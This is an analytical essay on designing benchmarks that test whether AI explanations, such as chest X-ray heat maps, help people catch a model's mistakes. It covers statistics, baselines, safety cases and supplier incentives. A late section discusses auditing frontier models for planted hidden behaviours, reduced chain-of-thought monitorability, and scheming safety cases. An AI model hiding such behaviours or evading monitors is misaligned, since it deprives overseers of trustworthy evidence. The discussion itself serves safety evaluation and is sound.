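The supplier also has to make a claim that could prove false. Haufe and colleagues point out that the inventors of LIME did not define which features it ought to highlight. The algorithm became the definition of importance, and by that definition it cannot be wrong. A supplier's promise that its heat maps "support clinical decisions" is similarly hard to prove wrong. By contrast, an experiment could refute the claim that doctors who see the maps catch at least 95 per cent of the software's dangerous mistakes.

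The evidence required depends on what the supplier claims. If the supplier claims that its map shows what the model used, researchers can test the map on copies of the software with planted faults. If it claims that the map helps doctors, researchers have to test it with doctors. A claim about treatment would need a clinical trial because, as Haufe and colleagues warn, a change that alters a model's output may not help the patient. For example, treating a symptom can lower a risk score without affecting the disease.

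### Counting harm

The benchmark should weight cases by severity. A simple count of caught mistakes gives a small pneumothorax, which may heal by itself, the same weight as a large one, which can kill. Suppose the software makes 100 mistakes, ten of them in large cases. With one explanation, doctors miss the mistakes in two large cases and three small ones. With another, they miss eight in small cases and none in large ones. The first explanation has the better catch rate, 95 per cent against 92. But if the penalty is 100 points for a missed large case and 10 for a small one, the first explanation's total penalty is 230 points and the second's is 80.

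A benchmark should also report results for the worst groups of cases as well as the average. When a patient lies down for an X-ray, the air of a pneumothorax collects at the front of the chest, where it is harder to see on the film. If a test includes only six software mistakes on such films, doctors could catch all six and still have a true miss rate of up to 39 per cent for such mistakes. Every group that matters needs its own sample, and researchers have to name the groups before they see the results.

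A benchmark needs to count false reassurance separately, meaning cases where an explanation leads someone to accept a wrong output that they would otherwise have rejected. In the experiment with GPT-4o's written arguments, people appeared to accept more wrong predictions although their overall accuracy hardly changed. The harm may not show up in the net change in accepted wrong outputs either. Suppose doctors accept 12 wrong findings out of 153 without the map and ten with it. The map may have prevented eight mistakes and caused six. If the six were all large cases, the hospital would be worse off.

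To measure what the explanation adds, the benchmark needs a baseline in which people see the software's finding without an explanation. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe an experiment in which professional fraud analysts judged real online purchases. None of three popular explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, improved their decisions compared with the model's score alone. In a second experiment, volunteers matched documents, as a stand-in for assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Most of those who saw highlights from popular methods believed the highlights helped, but they made worse decisions than people who saw only the score.

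The other baseline is a random explanation. In Lai and Tan's study of fake reviews, random highlights produced most of the gain that highlighting the model's own top words did. For X-rays, the control could be a map from another patient's film, which would look genuine without carrying any information about the case. A scatter of random dots would be a poor control because doctors would recognise it as nonsense.

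### Which cases, and how many

The supplier must not have seen the test films. Some of the films should also differ in kind from the training data, such as those from a new scanner or from patients younger than any in that data, because a perfect record on familiar films puts no limit on the failure rate for unfamiliar ones.

Researchers have to fix the sample size in advance, or they could keep adding cases and stop when the results happened to look good. To show with 95 per cent confidence that doctors catch at least 95 per cent of dangerous mistakes, researchers need to test 59 mistakes and find that doctors catch all of them, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. To show that doctors catch at least 99 per cent, they need 299 mistakes, again with none missed.

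A rule that allows no misses often fails good explanations. If doctors catch 99 per cent of mistakes with an explanation, they have only a 55 per cent chance of catching all 59. A larger test can allow a few misses. Under all three plans in the table, an explanation has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing if doctors catch only 95 per cent of mistakes with it.

| Mistakes in the test | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if doctors really catch 99% |
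|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |

The last element is a retest whenever the model or the explanation method changes. The new version may be right about films that its predecessor got wrong and wrong about others, so researchers have to find its mistakes first rather than just show doctors the old films again.

### A specification for the X-ray software

Suppose a supplier provides a labelled heat map with every finding, including "no pneumothorax", and wants hospitals to treat the map as a safeguard against missed cases. The specification below is invented, except for the statistics used to justify the sample size.

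| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Hazard and user | A junior emergency doctor, working at night, sends home a patient whose pneumothorax the software missed |
| Decision and scores | Order a CT scan or send the patient home. A missed large pneumothorax costs 100 points, a missed small one 10, and an unnecessary scan 2 |
| Claim | Doctors who see the map order a scan for at least 95% of patients whose large pneumothorax the software missed |
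| Severity | Researchers report large and small cases separately, then combine them using the scores |
| Groups | Films of patients lying down, films with a chest drain, children, films from a new type of scanner, and all other films |
| Baselines | The software's finding and likelihood without a map, and the same with a map from another patient |
| Unseen cases | Films from hospitals that supplied no training data, with CT scans as ground truth |
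| False reassurance | Three doctors read each film under each condition. A radiologist reviews every film on which more of them accept a wrong finding with the map than without it |
| Sample | 153 different large cases that the software missed in each group, with no more than three misses, counting one doctor per film chosen in advance |
| Retest | After any change to the model or the map |

To pass, the claim has to hold in every group, and the map has to score better on average than both baselines. The comparison with the baselines is needed because doctors could catch every mistake by ordering a scan for everybody, or might catch 95 per cent without the map. These scores make a scan worthwhile when the chance of a large pneumothorax is above about 2 per cent.

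Assessing five groups separately makes the test harder to pass. If doctors using an explanation catch 99 per cent of the mistakes in each group, the explanation has about a 70 per cent chance of passing in all five. With 59 mistakes per group and no misses allowed, that chance would be 5 per cent. Some groups may also be too small to test. If the hospitals cannot find 153 suitable films of children, the supplier has to leave children out of its claim.

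### What an enriched sample costs

If dangerous mistakes occur in 1 per cent of readings, collecting 299 of them takes about 30,000 readings. Collecting the 765 mistakes the specification calls for would take at least 76,500. Researchers can avoid asking doctors to read so many films by running the software on a large archive, picking out the films it gets wrong, and mixing them with a smaller number that it gets right. This is called enriching the sample.

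*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a seminar at the German computer science centre Dagstuhl, outlines a medical study of this kind, in which experts correct an AI system that classifies tumours. Each expert sees 20 images, and the system gets three wrong. The report advises against many more mistakes because participants might quickly lose trust in the system. With three mistakes in every 20 films, the X-ray test would need 5,100 films instead of 76,500.

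However, doctors who encounter a mistake in one film in seven probably look harder than doctors who encounter one in a hundred. The radiologists in the breast-screening study similarly found more of the planted cancers in the laboratory than at work. The catch rate from an enriched sample is therefore probably too high, and planting wrong findings on the ward could help to show how large the difference is.

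Enrichment also distorts the ratio of useful to needless interventions. Suppose doctors with the map overrule 95 per cent of wrong findings and 4 per cent of right ones. In 10,000 test readings with 15 per cent mistakes, they would correct 1,425 findings and wrongly overrule 340. In 10,000 ward readings with 1 per cent mistakes, they would correct 95 and wrongly overrule 396. Researchers have to measure the two rates separately and weight them by the ward's proportions of wrong and right findings when they calculate an average score.

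The archive may be unrepresentative. Hospitals mostly order CT scans for patients someone is already worried about, so an archive that uses CT scans as ground truth will contain few collapsed lungs that nobody suspected. Doctors may need the most help with these cases. Researchers could look for some of them among patients who went home and came back a few days later.

The Dagstuhl outline leaves open whether to tell participants the system's real accuracy or a preset figure such as 95 per cent. For a safety test, they should get the figure the supplier gives its customers, since doctors on the ward will have read the same one. This misleads participants about how often the software will be wrong in the session, so the researchers would have to tell them afterwards.

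### How the result enters a safety case

Passing the benchmark would support one step in a safety case for the X-ray software, but would not show that the software is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, cite the Health Foundation's view that writing a safety case exposes unstated assumptions. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), developers should start the safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until they retire the system.

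For the X-ray software, the argument might combine the claim that the software misses no more than 2 per cent of large pneumothoraces with the claim that doctors miss no more than 5 per cent of the ones the software missed. Together they imply that no more than one patient in 1,000 with a large pneumothorax goes home with it undetected. The two rates can be multiplied without assuming that doctors and software fail independently, because the benchmark tests the doctors on the cases the software missed.

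A reviewer would then look for what *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument. An unresolved defeater shows that the argument is incomplete. One defeater here is that doctors were probably more alert in the test than they will be at work. Another is that the archive contained few unsuspected cases. The supplier can answer with more evidence, such as results from findings planted on the ward, or make a weaker claim.

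Individual explanations can also serve as evidence. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) write in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that explanations can help a developer justify its choice of model and training data to a regulator before deployment, and that explanations of critical predictions can update the hospital's confidence in the system afterwards. For example, if the maps begin to highlight chest drains much more often than they did in the test, the hospital should investigate before a patient comes to harm. McDermid and colleagues stress that people have to answer for the developers' own decisions, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer cases, because no explanation method can justify them.

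*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), by some of the same researchers, works through a safety argument for a program that advises when to take patients off a ventilator. It concludes that explanations are useful evidence but cannot establish safety by themselves, and that developers have to produce new ones when they update the model.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes making explainability a core safety function within the standards that Britain's National Health Service applies to health software. Explanations would then become a regular part of the safety file. But adding a supplier's heat maps to the file doesn't strengthen the safety argument if nobody has tested them.

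### When the supplier has an interest in the answer

The supplier usually chooses the explanation method, writes the safety case and profits if the hospital accepts it. Haufe and colleagues, citing Bordt and colleagues (2022), warn that such a supplier can pick whichever of several conflicting explanations suits it. They also cite work showing that people can manipulate explanation methods directly, and that developers can choose the metric on which their own method does best.

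A supplier can mislead itself in the same way without being dishonest. Suppose its engineers try five methods with four settings each, and all 20 versions are slightly too weak to deserve a pass. Each has a 5 per cent chance of passing the doctors' test by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 64 per cent. If the supplier reported only a version that passed, its evidence would appear strong.

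The supplier should therefore submit a single version, with all its settings fixed, to an outside body that holds the films and runs the test. The hospital should receive exactly that version. It should also store each decision with the map the doctor saw, because after an accident the supplier would have a strong interest in the result and could generate a new map that makes the doctor look careless.

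### What existing proposals contribute

The specification borrows from several proposals that address different parts of the problem. Haufe and colleagues propose six steps for developers: find out what information users need, state that need as a formal problem, design a method to solve it, analyse the method mathematically, test it on data with known explanations, and only then improve other qualities such as robustness. The first two steps would force a supplier to say what its heat map means. Haufe and colleagues accept that tests with known explanations validate a method only partly, because artificial data cannot cover every real setting. None of the six steps requires a measured improvement in anyone's decisions, so a supplier could complete them all without showing the map to a doctor.

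Chen and Talwalkar start from the decision instead. In their workflow, researchers and experts define a specific use, choose explanation methods and baselines without explanations, and run tests that take less effort before a study with real users. One of these tests uses simulated users. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a program on the information a participant would see, including the explanation, and measure how often it gives the right answer on new cases. If the program does better with one kind of explanation than another, the first probably contains more useful information.

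*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) used simulated users on the fraud task, and their results matched the disappointing result from real analysts. This match is limited support for simulation, because a simulation that never detected a benefit would also have produced it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, considers it unrealistic for now to replace people with simulations, partly because cognitive biases affect human decisions.

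Tests with simulated users can also underestimate how much an explanation helps people. A program that already reads the film well may gain nothing from a heat map that would help a tired doctor. Chen and Talwalkar recommend simulations only for choosing which explanations to test on people, and even then, a supplier should not discard a map designed to direct attention just because a program did not benefit from it.

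Schuster and Boge propose checking consistency first within one explanation method and then between methods. Their proposal builds on Richard Levins's argument that a result deserves more trust when models with different faults all lead to it. The benchmark should start with these checks because they can rule out an unstable map early, but they are not enough to show that a map should pass.

The Dagstuhl report follows the same order, with technical checks before user studies, and adapts its criteria to the purpose. For audits, Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring how well the auditor understands the system, whether explanations are faithful and stable, how many cases they cover, and how much the auditor says she trusts the system. They consider the joint performance of people and AI irrelevant to an audit. This omits the most important outcome, the auditor's decision to approve or reject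 a system, which researchers can measure by counting how many faulty systems she approves. Her reported trust adds little, because earlier experiments found that people's trust could rise when explanations hid a fault.

### A drone and a language model

The same ten elements apply to a mission-critical task, with different contents. Suppose software estimates the position of an unarmed survey drone over an empty sea and shows the operator which sensors it relied on. The hazard is that the operator accepts a wrong position and loses the drone. The operator can continue, switch to a backup system or turn back, and the outcomes can be scored in money. If the owner accepts catching 90 per cent of dangerous errors, a test needs only 29 such errors, provided all of them are caught. A simulator can produce these errors easily, but only the kinds of failure its designers thought of, so the test should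 include some real incidents.

How long an explanation takes matters more for the drone than for the X-ray. In the ventilator example that McDermid and colleagues describe, one fast attribution method took one to two minutes to produce an explanation on a modest computer. If the operator has 20 seconds, the test has to include that delay, and an explanation that arrives too late should count as no explanation, though it could still help an investigator afterwards.

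The hardest case is the release of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that such a system meets a standard definition of safety-critical in some uses. The people who decide whether to release, restrict or withhold the model would use the explanation, and the hazard is that they release a model with a dangerous hidden behaviour. A testable claim would be that auditors using a given interpretability tool reject at least 95 per cent of faulty models and no more than 10 per cent of sound ones. As baselines, some auditors would only chat with the models, and others would get descriptions of random features.

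No existing test comes close to supporting such a claim. AuditBench covers only 14 hidden behaviours, and none of its models is free of faults. Even if auditors had found all 14 behaviours, they might still miss up to 19 per cent of similar ones. Natural faults may also be harder to find than planted ones, so passing the test would not be enough to justify a release. Failure could still be a reason to remove the tool's evidence from a safety case.

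The literature on safety cases for AI already relies mainly on observed behaviour. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the evidence these cases use. It lists six core references for mechanistic evidence, which explains a model's behaviour, and at least 26 for evidence from tests, user studies and attempts to provoke failures.

Developers' reports on new models can still show when a retest is due. OpenAI, for example, reported a drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. If an earlier safety case had relied on an overseer reading the chain of thought, that step would need to be reassessed, and the release committee would need to know how many dangerous actions the overseer now misses. Developers have an interest in the answer, so outsiders should check it. Such checks are feasible, since *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of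 Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) cites a published external review of a DeepMind safety case about scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals).

### Cost, reuse and training to the test

The most obvious objection is cost. In the X-ray specification, three doctors read each of 5,100 films under each of three conditions. At two minutes per reading, the 45,900 readings take 1,530 hours, or about 31 hours for each of 50 doctors. The supplier also has to find and check the archive films. This is a large expense for a small company. Chen and Talwalkar report that even their much smaller study was hard to organise because the fraud analysts had to leave their normal work to take part.

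Suppliers can reduce the cost by running the cheapest tests first and stopping after a failure. Several suppliers could share an archive and the doctors who read the films without a map, although each product's mistakes would need separate readings. Only suppliers that want hospitals to rely on an explanation as a safeguard need the full test. A supplier that offers the map only to help doctors find the right area faster can run a smaller study, but the hospital would then have to show that the software is safe enough without assuming that the map helps doctors catch the software's mistakes.

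The results of such a benchmark should apply to only one use, though some may object to this limit. A map that helps junior doctors with collapsed lungs may be useless for fractures, and regulators likewise approve a medicine for particular conditions. Researchers can still reuse the form of the specification, the statistical plans and much of the software. The Dagstuhl seminar aimed to develop experiment designs that other researchers could adapt.

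A more serious problem is that suppliers will adjust their products to pass the benchmark once they know it decides who can sell to hospitals. Keeping the films secret, replacing them regularly and limiting the number of attempts would make it harder to pass by memorising cases or by luck. A supplier could then improve its score mainly by helping doctors make better decisions on new films. Making the maps more persuasive would not help, because doctors would also accept more wrong findings, which would raise the false reassurance count.

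A supplier could still game the benchmark by showing a strange-looking map whenever its software is unsure, much as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation. The product could pass because the maps really would help doctors make better decisions. If anyone will act on the reasons an explanation gives, the benchmark also has to test whether those reasons are faithful, using copies of the software in which researchers have planted the reasons.
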